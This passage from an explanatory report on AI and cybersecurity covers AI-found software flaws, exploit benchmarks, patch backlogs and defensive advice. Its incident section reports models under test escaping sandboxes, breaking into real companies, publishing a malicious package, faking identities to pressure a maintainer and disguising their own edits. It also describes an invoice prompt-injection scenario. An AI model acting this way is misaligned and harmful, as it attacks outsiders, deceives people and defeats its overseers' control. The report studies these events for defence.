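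The result is still useful because the attacker sometimes failed even though the flaws were there. Schütz said that an agent cannot get in without a flaw, not that it will get in if there is one. A company that cannot remove every weakness can still make an attack fail by noticing it in time. However, the exercises began after an initial breach, so they tested how well a defender contains an intruder, not how well it keeps one out. Closing connections is also easier in an exercise, where no employee needs the VPN gateway for work.

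### What a failed attack proves

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attack on the Zero Energy network, while the next models compromised it in every run that finished. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the network's owner might have taken those failures as a sign that it had no exploitable flaw.

A test's budget and tools can produce the same false comfort. On the university network, OpenAI's programming agent Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes with a handful of findings, while the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which used the same GPT-5 model, kept working and scored higher. A company that hires an agent to test its gateway and gets an empty report has learned that one model, with one set of tools and one budget, found no way in. That result is useful but soon goes out of date, and the company would have to repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

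## Searches of real software: AI finding flaws nobody knew

Most controlled tests start from a flaw researchers already know about. AI models also search software in everyday use for flaws nobody has reported, and in 2026 they found thousands. These searches are the main evidence against relying on the second step of Schütz's argument, that AI mainly speeds up attacks on known weaknesses. If attackers can find new flaws cheaply, faster patching will stop fewer of their attacks.

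### How a search works

The model reads a program's source code, identifies a possible flaw, runs a test to confirm it, and writes a report for the program's maintainers. For example, in the program that copies a message into a 64-byte space, the model might find that the program rejects lengths above 64 but not negative ones. It would then run the program on a message that gives its length as −1 and check whether the program crashes.

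The test matters because language models often report flaws that don't exist, and a maintainer can reproduce a crash in minutes. A logic bug causes no crash, so the model has to show the harm another way, such as by reading a private record without logging in.

Automated searches for software flaws are older than language models. At a May 2026 press briefing, published as Science Media Center Germany's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), Konrad Rieck, a professor at the Technical University of Berlin, pointed out that Google's fuzz-testing projects had found thousands of errors over almost ten years. Unlike a fuzz tester, a language model can work out from the code which input is likely to cause trouble, and it can look for mistakes that never cause a crash.

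### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's agent for finding software flaws, Big Sleep, is a joint project of its security researchers and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a small database built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 more flaws, in programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video. The agent found and reproduced each of them by itself, and a human expert checked the reports before they went out.

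Attackers may already know of a flaw that defenders don't. Google said that only attackers knew of another SQLite flaw, from July 2025, and that they were about to use it. Google's analysts had seen signs that an attack was being prepared, and Big Sleep helped them locate the flaw in time for a fix. SQLite's users could have done nothing about the flaw before that fix.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether AI systems could repair flaws as well as find them. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The organisers could calculate a success rate only because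 they had planted flaws themselves, since nobody knows how many flaws a search of ordinary software misses.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's searches in 2026 were much larger. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the browser Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. In April, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public but, through Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

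Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as the earlier model had found when it searched the browser shortly before, so the first search had been far from finding all the flaws. Rieck cautions that not every bug Mozilla reports is a security problem.

Anthropic wrote in April that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's findings, a flaw in OpenBSD was 27 years old, one in the related system FreeBSD was 17 and one in FFmpeg was 16. The OpenBSD flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but nobody reported it then. It only lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, while the FreeBSD flaw lets an attacker take complete control without logging in.

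In October, Anthropic reported that at least 129,000 verified flaws had been found under Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these, including some from Anthropic's own open-source searches, were rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because it had survey data from only some of its partners. Most of the flaws are in the partners' own software, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

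Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source programs it searches itself. On 2 November it listed 37,966 "candidates", meaning every crash or suspected flaw that the models produced, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first. The models also overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and only 62.4% deserved that rating.

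Maintainers can be stricter than the firms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2%. But Anthropic's rate counts a bug as real even if the maintainer considers it harmless and won't fix it, and the scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Results from one well-tested program also can't represent all 680.

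VulnCheck's other criticism is that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws it could trace to Anthropic, which it regards as evidence against the "danger narrative". The number fits that view, but it would also be low if the programme were fixing flaws before attackers learned of them, as intended. It doesn't show how dangerous the flaws would have been if criminals had found them first.

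Even on a sceptical reading, AI can find many serious flaws that people and older tools had missed for years. None of them is a counterexample to Schütz's sentence. "The vulnerabilities are all already there, we just don't know where they are," Rieck said in German at the May briefing. He added that the next model might find 500 more and shock everyone, but those flaws exist today too. Rieck is making Schütz's point about unknown flaws, which a company can still have after installing every available patch.

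### From a flaw to a break-in

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to work out how to use it to get into a system. For example, a program that writes a few bytes past the end of a reserved space in memory will usually crash. To take it over, an attacker has to control which bytes it writes, work out what lies next to them in memory, and make the program run the attacker's instructions instead of its own.

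Thorsten Holz, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, described a test of this skill at the same briefing. He said that a person needs days or weeks to exploit a flaw in a browser or in the core of an operating system. For the test, reported in *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received a description and an input that triggers it, then had two hours to get its own code running on the target without permission.

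With the target's standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21. One of these defences shuffles the layout of a program's memory, so the attacker can't know in advance where in memory to attack.

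One of the tasks shows how much work it takes to turn a crash into an exploit. An older model, GPT-5.4, started from a five-line program that crashed a special test version of Chrome's JavaScript engine but produced only a harmless error message in the normal version. The agent worked out the underlying mistake and used it to read memory it should not have been able to access. It used what it read to calculate where certain system functions were, then made the engine call one of them. The same agent failed when the standard defences were on.

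So for memory errors in well-protected software, exploitation was still a significant obstacle in the spring of 2026, but it was already shrinking. Mythos Preview solved more tasks when it had six hours instead of two, and the models of autumn 2026 are considerably stronger. In *ExploitBench* (2026), a narrower test of 41 flaws in the same JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview used 18 of them to run its own code.

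The agents also found some flaws themselves during the test. In another 69 tasks for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5, the agent got in through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it judged the given flaw unusable and searched the program for another. Some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data, since the programs were old versions.

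Logic flaws have no comparable obstacle. Anyone who notices that the small company's invoice page shows other people's invoices can exploit the flaw by changing a number in the web address. A model that is good at finding such flaws is therefore also good at using them to break in.

### Have attackers used flaws that AI found?

At least one group of criminals very probably built an attack around such a flaw. On 11 May 2026, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google's threat analysts described the first attacker they had identified with a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

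The exploit was a short Python program that bypassed the second step of a login in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, which Google did not name. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the criminals used a language model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the code about whom to trust, a kind of error that older automated tools tend to miss.

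Google's evidence, which includes clues in the program itself, supports its belief that AI was involved but does not prove it. Even if AI wrote the exploit, a person could in principle have found the flaw. Google did not identify the model. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google considers Mythos unlikely. If the criminals did not use Mythos, keeping the strongest model away from the public did not prevent this attack.

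The case shows a limit of standard advice, including the Swiss agency's. A company that used this tool could have installed every patch and required multi-factor authentication, and the attackers would still have got past the second factor because the flaw was in the defence itself.

Google also reported that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia use AI to research vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. That doesn't show that their attacks succeeded. Because such groups are the least likely to be caught using a new flaw, one stopped attack is weak evidence of how often attackers use AI to exploit unknown flaws. It does show that criminals could do so half a year before Schütz spoke to SRF.

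### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, ten days after the interview, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced the most far-reaching findings so far. Each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while trying out unreleased models. The companies wrote that the flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed".

Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody has published a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. If somebody discovers a shortcut, every program that relies on that calculation being slow was already weaker than its makers thought. The programs would be weak without containing any mistake, like a router that followed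 the WEP standard exactly. Even a formal proof that a program carries out its encryption method correctly would not reveal a weakness in the method.

The companies said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they found the weaknesses or describe how much computing an attack would need. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they also withheld the exact dates of discovery. The example of prime numbers is therefore only an illustration, not a guess at what they found.

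Three days earlier, US agencies had alarmed people with two notices that were hard to reconcile. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if an attack is possible but expensive, or if it mainly endangers secrets that must last for decades. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without knowing which methods are affected.

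The three questions still have answers. The flaw existed. As far as the public knows, nobody was aware of it until 2026, although an intelligence agency that had found it earlier would probably not have said so. No patch could have repaired the mathematics, but an organisation could have switched to the post-quantum standards, which NIST published in 2024 out of concern about quantum computers. A defender can therefore sometimes remove an unknown flaw by replacing the whole method for another reason. Hardly anyone had finished switching. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

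An earlier case went better for the defenders. In July, Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. According to Netzwoche's *KI fordert die Kryptologie heraus* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it because repairing it would have required keys so large that it would have lost its advantage over its rivals. No system in use depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this, because the world was just choosing its new methods.

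Netzwoche's article summarises an assessment by the Swiss NCSC itself, which describes AI as a means both of breaking cryptography and of improving it.

### Who finds the flaw first

The usual reply is that defenders can run the same search, and they do have some advantages. A software maker has the source code, which attackers often lack, and it can search a program before anybody uses it. After finding a flaw, it only has to fix it, while an attacker has to build an exploit. A single patch can protect every user who installs it. Rieck said that, in principle, finding a flaw is always good, because each one found potentially leaves one fewer.

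Defenders can also get the strongest models earlier or with fewer restrictions. In one Anthropic evaluation, safeguards stopped ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt on every attack task, while the same model completed 34 of 50 tasks for vetted security testers. This advantage is temporary because open-weight models are catching up. In May, Holz expected them to match the strongest models within six months to a year, and his colleague Jonas Geiping thought it might take only four to six months.

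The main difficulty with the reply is repair, which AI has not accelerated as much as discovery. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's counts on 22 May, which makes a comparison possible:

| Open-source flaws from Anthropic's searches | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
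| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Each week over this period, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports, and they patched about 23 flaws. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the reports open in November. The real backlog is probably smaller because Anthropic misses some patches. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those may need no fix, as happened at curl.

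Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws already patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it did not yet include the slow cases. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. The maintainers' workload plausibly explains the delay, but his objection to the secrecy is fair. Other critics have understated the repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated VulnCheck's figure of 217 flaws fixed in seven months, which is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public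 ledger. The dashboard showed 629 on the same date, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster than volunteers. Businesses used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites warnings from two security companies that these patches can introduce new flaws.

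Delay matters only if attackers are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. At an invented rate of 2% a week, the chance of that would reach 4% after two weeks, 23% after 13 weeks (roughly the 90 days that makers traditionally get before a finder publishes) and 41% after half a year. Separate searches do find the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, 18 of the flaws whose details Anthropic had revealed by September already had a patch before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

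Overlap helps attackers until the flaw is patched and defenders afterwards, because the patch removes a flaw the attackers would have used. Defenders still can't count on finding every flaw. Rieck said he could prove that no model will ever find all possible flaws, though one might find almost all that occur in practice.

A patch also has to be installed. Once the maker of the small company's VPN gateway releases one, anyone can learn about the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. The Swiss agency's advice to install critical patches within 24 hours therefore becomes more urgent when AI helps a defender find a flaw first. If an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, there is no patch to install, and a company has to rely on the agency's other advice, such as exposing fewer systems and granting fewer access rights.

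In May, Rieck said attackers had the advantage for now, though not a huge one, and expected systems to become safer once the wave of new flaws had passed. Holz predicted a difficult phase of one to three years. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell products to counter the threat, but the repair figures provide reasonable support for their warning.

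The gains will also be uneven. Firefox users benefit from Mozilla's searches just by accepting updates, but nobody at Mozilla or Anthropic will search the small company's invoice page. An attacker's agent may come across the page while scanning the internet, and only the company or the programmer it paid to build the page could check it for flaws first.

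## Accidents in model tests: weak systems, deceived people and planted code

In 2026 an AI agent accidentally found a real company's neglected web application, much as an attacker's agent might find the invoice page. The agent, an unreleased Anthropic model, was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice machine and retrieving hidden data. When it could not reach the machine, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into the company's application.

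Models from several companies attacked real systems or people during security tests that year. The testers kept records of what the models did, so these accidents are better documented than most break-ins. In some, the model tried to get in by deceiving a person or planting code it had written itself, and neither method would have been on a list of known software flaws.

### Break-ins through weak systems

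Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. The testing company Irregular built all the exercises. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could leave the test environment without exploiting anything. OpenAI's models, by contrast, used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment that July, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

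In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Freestone (2026) reports in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* that Irregular also described the model exploiting real vulnerabilities there.

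The unreleased model got in by reading login details on a debugging page that the owner had left open to the internet, and by sending text that the application treated as a database command. The model later identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic wrote that its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. It did not say which case involved weak passwords, but it was probably the Opus 4.7 attacks, since Anthropic described other ways in for the other two cases. All these weaknesses existed before the test, and the owners could have fixed them at any time.

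These break-ins fit Schütz's argument well. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly argued that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

The accidents also provide evidence of break-ins the victims missed, which incident reports usually lack. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

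In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's first search missed the case, and the company has not yet examined it as closely as the others.

Google and Meta had similar accidents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake by Google's testing partner. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

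The testers' own systems therefore had flaws too. In Anthropic's case, the connection had been open from the start without Anthropic or Irregular knowing, and checking the connections beforehand could have revealed it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the accidents had different causes but that in each case nobody was monitoring the tests.

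### The malicious package

The remaining Anthropic case involved planted code. The exercise included written instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a certain package of ready-made code from PyPI. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so whoever registered the name would control what the developers installed. Claude Mythos 5 identified this and, after a long effort to open an account, published a malicious package under that name.

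PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner exposed working login details to the code it was checking. The package sent them to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database.

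The malicious code was new, so nobody could have found it beforehand by searching existing software. The security company was already vulnerable because its scanner ran code from strangers where that code could reach a valid login. This was a configuration flaw, which the company could have fixed without waiting for a patch. PyPI's part is harder to classify, because the registry is meant to let strangers publish code.

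Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July but revised its view in September, because it had found that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. This matters to anyone who trains or supervises such models, but it doesn't affect whether a flaw let the model in, because the exposed login would have worked whatever the model concluded.

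### The maintainer who refused

The obstacle was a person in a test by the UK's AISI, whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

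In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise with a supply chain attack. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. The model looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes from outsiders to accept, and created fake identities to pressure one of them. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, one account posed as another human user and endorsed the change. The model also sent targeted emails with malicious content and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

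When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer still refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

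Deceiving people is already a common way to break in, but here the person who has to be deceived is the project's maintainer. The maintainer doesn't work for the organisations that use the project's code, so none of them could have trained or supervised this person.

A smaller case followed in October, during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether models act as intended. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events, all involving the testing company Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Here too, there is stronger evidence that the agents attempted deception than that it was likely to succeed.

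Agents have put pressure on maintainers outside tests as well. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's proposed change, the agent published a personal attack to make the maintainer reconsider, according to Anthropic.

### Few cases and unusual conditions

The first three Anthropic incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because nobody had asked the models to attack real companies and perhaps few of them tried. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity, so the small number probably isn't due to carelessness in the July review.

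The test conditions could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic's usual filters were off. The company found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents, but a criminal running an open-weight model would not face those filters. The exercises were also long and difficult. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. In other runs, it attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed.

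*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the attack on the maintainer was an isolated case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were made up.

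These percentages measure how often a model attacks outsiders without being asked. For a company worried about criminals, what a model can do when asked matters more. The reasons the models gave for stopping are also more useful than the percentages. Mythos 5 and two other models mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, and in one run Mythos 5 could not get an email address or open a GitHub account. Ordinary checks on new accounts can therefore stop this kind of attack, even if the project's review procedure is weak.

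The simulation can't show how often real maintainers would accept the code. In AISI's account, only one real maintainer reviewed such a change and refused it, which is too few cases to estimate a success rate.

### Was the flaw already there?

Suppose the maker of the small company's VPN gateway uses a free library that one volunteer maintains, and that on Monday neither the gateway nor the library has a flaw. On Tuesday the volunteer accepts a change from a helpful stranger that contains a hidden way in. On Thursday the maker releases an update that includes the change, and the company installs it at once. On Friday the stranger breaks in.

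Schütz's claim was true on Friday, because the intruder used a flaw in the gateway. The gateway met his condition of having no vulnerability on Monday, but that did not keep it safe, because an attacker who can get code accepted can change the system. The second step of his argument, that AI mainly speeds up attacks on existing weaknesses, applies to this break-in only if the volunteer's way of reviewing changes was itself a weakness.

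There are good reasons to call weak review a flaw. The broad official definitions include procedures and internal controls, and review is the control meant to keep malicious code out. A project can often improve its review, for example by requiring a second person's approval. Calling weak review a flaw also directs investigators to the cause. If they just delete the hidden code and close the case, whoever planted it can come back under another name.

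In 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, after contributing to it for more than two years. Other accounts had pressed its overworked maintainer to accept help. The planted code received a CVE number like any other flaw, but the trust that let it in was not recorded as a flaw.

The main objection is that an open-source project exists to accept code from strangers, so it has to rely on somebody's judgement. If that reliance is a vulnerability, no such project can remove it, as with the bribed administrator. Whether a procedure is called a vulnerability can also depend too much on the outcome. The maintainer in AISI's test stopped the attack by reviewing the change carefully and rejecting it. If the same person had been tired and accepted it, investigators would probably have called the same procedure a vulnerability.

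Review makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. If a maintainer catches 95% of malicious changes, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With a second reviewer who is equally good and judges independently, each malicious change has a 0.25% chance of getting through, and the chance over 20 attempts drops to about 5%. In practice reviewers influence one another, which is why Mythos 5's fake endorsement was a sensible tactic. AI agents make this problem worse because they can make many attempts with little effort, as they can when guessing passwords.

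A weakness can reasonably be called a vulnerability if somebody could have named the missing safeguard before the attack. The security company's scanner is clearly a vulnerability by this test, because it should not have exposed a working login to unknown code. A volunteer's sole control over widely used code is one too, even if the project cannot find a second reviewer. If two competent people check a change carefully and are still deceived, that is better described as a remaining risk.

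### What the answer means for a defender

If weak review is a vulnerability, somebody has to be responsible for fixing it. A project can require a second approval, limit what new accounts may do, and test unfamiliar code where it can't reach anything valuable. AISI advises organisations to be careful when verifying outside code. The small company can't change how the volunteer works and probably doesn't know that the library exists. It can ask the gateway's maker which outside code the product contains and who checks it, though a company that small may not get an answer.

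If nobody can eliminate the risk of reviewers being deceived, the company has to plan for malicious code getting past them. The access limits and monitoring that help against a zero-day also help against such code.

Planted code also complicates the advice to install updates quickly. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, so anyone who waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided it. But a company that delays every update by a day leaves known flaws open to agents that can exploit them within hours. It can instead install critical security patches at once and hold back new packages and routine updates for a few days. This doesn't help if the planted code arrives in a security patch, because the company would install it within 24 hours, as the Swiss agency recommends.

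## Studies of defences: what to do first

The 24-hour rule for critical patches is the only one of the Swiss NCSC's six recommendations that cannot work until somebody else has found the flaw and written a fix. The other five can help against flaws that nobody has reported, so they become more valuable as AI gets better at finding new ones. Researchers have measured fairly well how much multi-factor authentication helps, but the case for some of the others rests mostly on reasoning and single incidents.

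### The Swiss list and the American advice

| Swiss recommendation | Must somebody know the flaw? | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Put fewer systems on the internet | No | Attacks on systems that stay reachable |
| Install critical patches within 24 hours | Yes, and its maker must have a patch | Zero-days and guessed passwords |
| Use MFA or passkeys | No | Bugs that skip the login |
| Grant the least privilege | No | The first break-in |
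| Watch for unusual behaviour | No | An intruder who finishes before anyone responds |
| Test for weaknesses regularly | No, the test may reveal it | Anything, until the owner fixes what the test found |

American agencies published similar advice within two weeks. CISA released an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), on 30 November and updated it the next day, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026). In the alert, CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Like the Swiss and British agencies, it regards speed and scale as the main change, and it writes that attackers' methods and the vulnerabilities they target stay the same. If the agencies are right, familiar defences still work, but organisations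 have less time to put them in place.

CISA's list covers the first five Swiss measures and adds three: dividing networks into segments, keeping logs on a separate system where an intruder can't alter them, and rehearsing what to do in an attack. CISA asks organisations to patch promptly, starting with the riskiest flaws, but doesn't set a deadline in hours.

The FBI's advice of 5 December differs more. Because AI agents chain small mistakes, the FBI tells organisations to start with the weaknesses on a path to critical systems rather than simply work down a list sorted by severity. At the small company with the VPN gateway, this would move the forgotten settings file with the administrator's password from the bottom to the top of the technician's list.

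The FBI also warns about a weakness in companies' own AI tools, which the Swiss advisory leaves out. Suppose the small company uses an AI assistant to read its suppliers' invoices. An attacker could send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The FBI recommends that no system that reads text from outside should be able to make payments, change records or alter settings without a person's approval. This rule works even if nobody knows which invoice contains the hidden instruction.

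### Fewer systems on the internet

Taking a system off the internet puts all its flaws out of an outsider's direct reach, including the ones nobody has found. The attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls needed to be able to reach their management pages. If those pages had been closed to outsiders, the weak passwords would not have been enough to get in.

An organisation can't close such pages unless it knows it has them, so the FBI recommends an inventory that includes the neglected systems ARTEX is good at finding and applications that individual departments set up for themselves. Administration pages should accept connections only from trusted networks.

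Insurance claims give some idea of the effect. Coalition, an American company that sells cyber insurance, reported that customers with a Cisco ASA firewall reachable from the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as customers without one. For devices from Fortinet, which makes FortiGate, the ratio was about two. An insurer loses money if it misjudges such risks, so the figures deserve some trust. But they compare different companies, and those that own these devices may be larger and more attractive to criminals, so removing a Cisco firewall would probably not cut the risk to a fifth.

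When a system has to stay online, the Swiss NCSC suggests blocking connections from certain countries or using an "allow list" of permitted IP addresses. Attackers can get round a country block with proxies, which are other people's machines that pass on their traffic. The FBI found attackers testing passwords this way, and a proxy in Zurich makes them look like Swiss visitors. An allow list is much harder to get round, but it suits a supplier that always connects from the same office better than employees whose home IP addresses change.

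### MFA and passkeys

A second proof of identity, known as multifactor authentication (MFA), makes a stolen password much less useful, even if nobody has noticed the theft. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft compared business accounts with and without MFA and estimated that it reduced the risk of a takeover by 99.22%. Among accounts whose passwords had already leaked, the reduction was 98.56%. Nobody assigned MFA to these accounts at random, and people who switch it on may be more careful in other ways, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

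The type of second proof matters too. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped all the automated attacks it studied and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Physical security keys stopped all three kinds of attack. An employee can read a code out to a caller or type it into a fake page, but a passkey or security key checks the site's address and gives a fake site nothing useful.

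Targeted attacks used to be rare because each one took a person hours to prepare. AI agents can prepare them in bulk, so the 76% may become the more relevant figure. CISA therefore asks for "phishing-resistant" MFA and tells organisations to switch off older login methods, some of which accept a password alone. The Swiss advisory accepts either MFA or passkeys, which is easier to follow but allows MFA that is not phishing-resistant.

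The Swiss agency also writes that the protection should apply "without exception", and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a company has 300 accounts, and each has a 1% chance per year of being taken over without MFA. The chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If MFA cuts the risk for each account by 99.22%, the chance drops to about 2%. If the company exempts ten of the accounts, the chance rises to about 12%, and those ten would account for most of the remaining risk.

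The measured benefit of MFA for a whole organisation is much smaller than 99%. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. In 2023 it reported that organisations with MFA on all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than the others. Both results can be right, because MFA protects logins very well but attackers also come in through software bugs and suppliers. Clients may also overstate their security on the questionnaires. MFA itself can have a bug too, as with the Google zero-day that skipped the second step of a login.

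### Limiting and noticing an intruder

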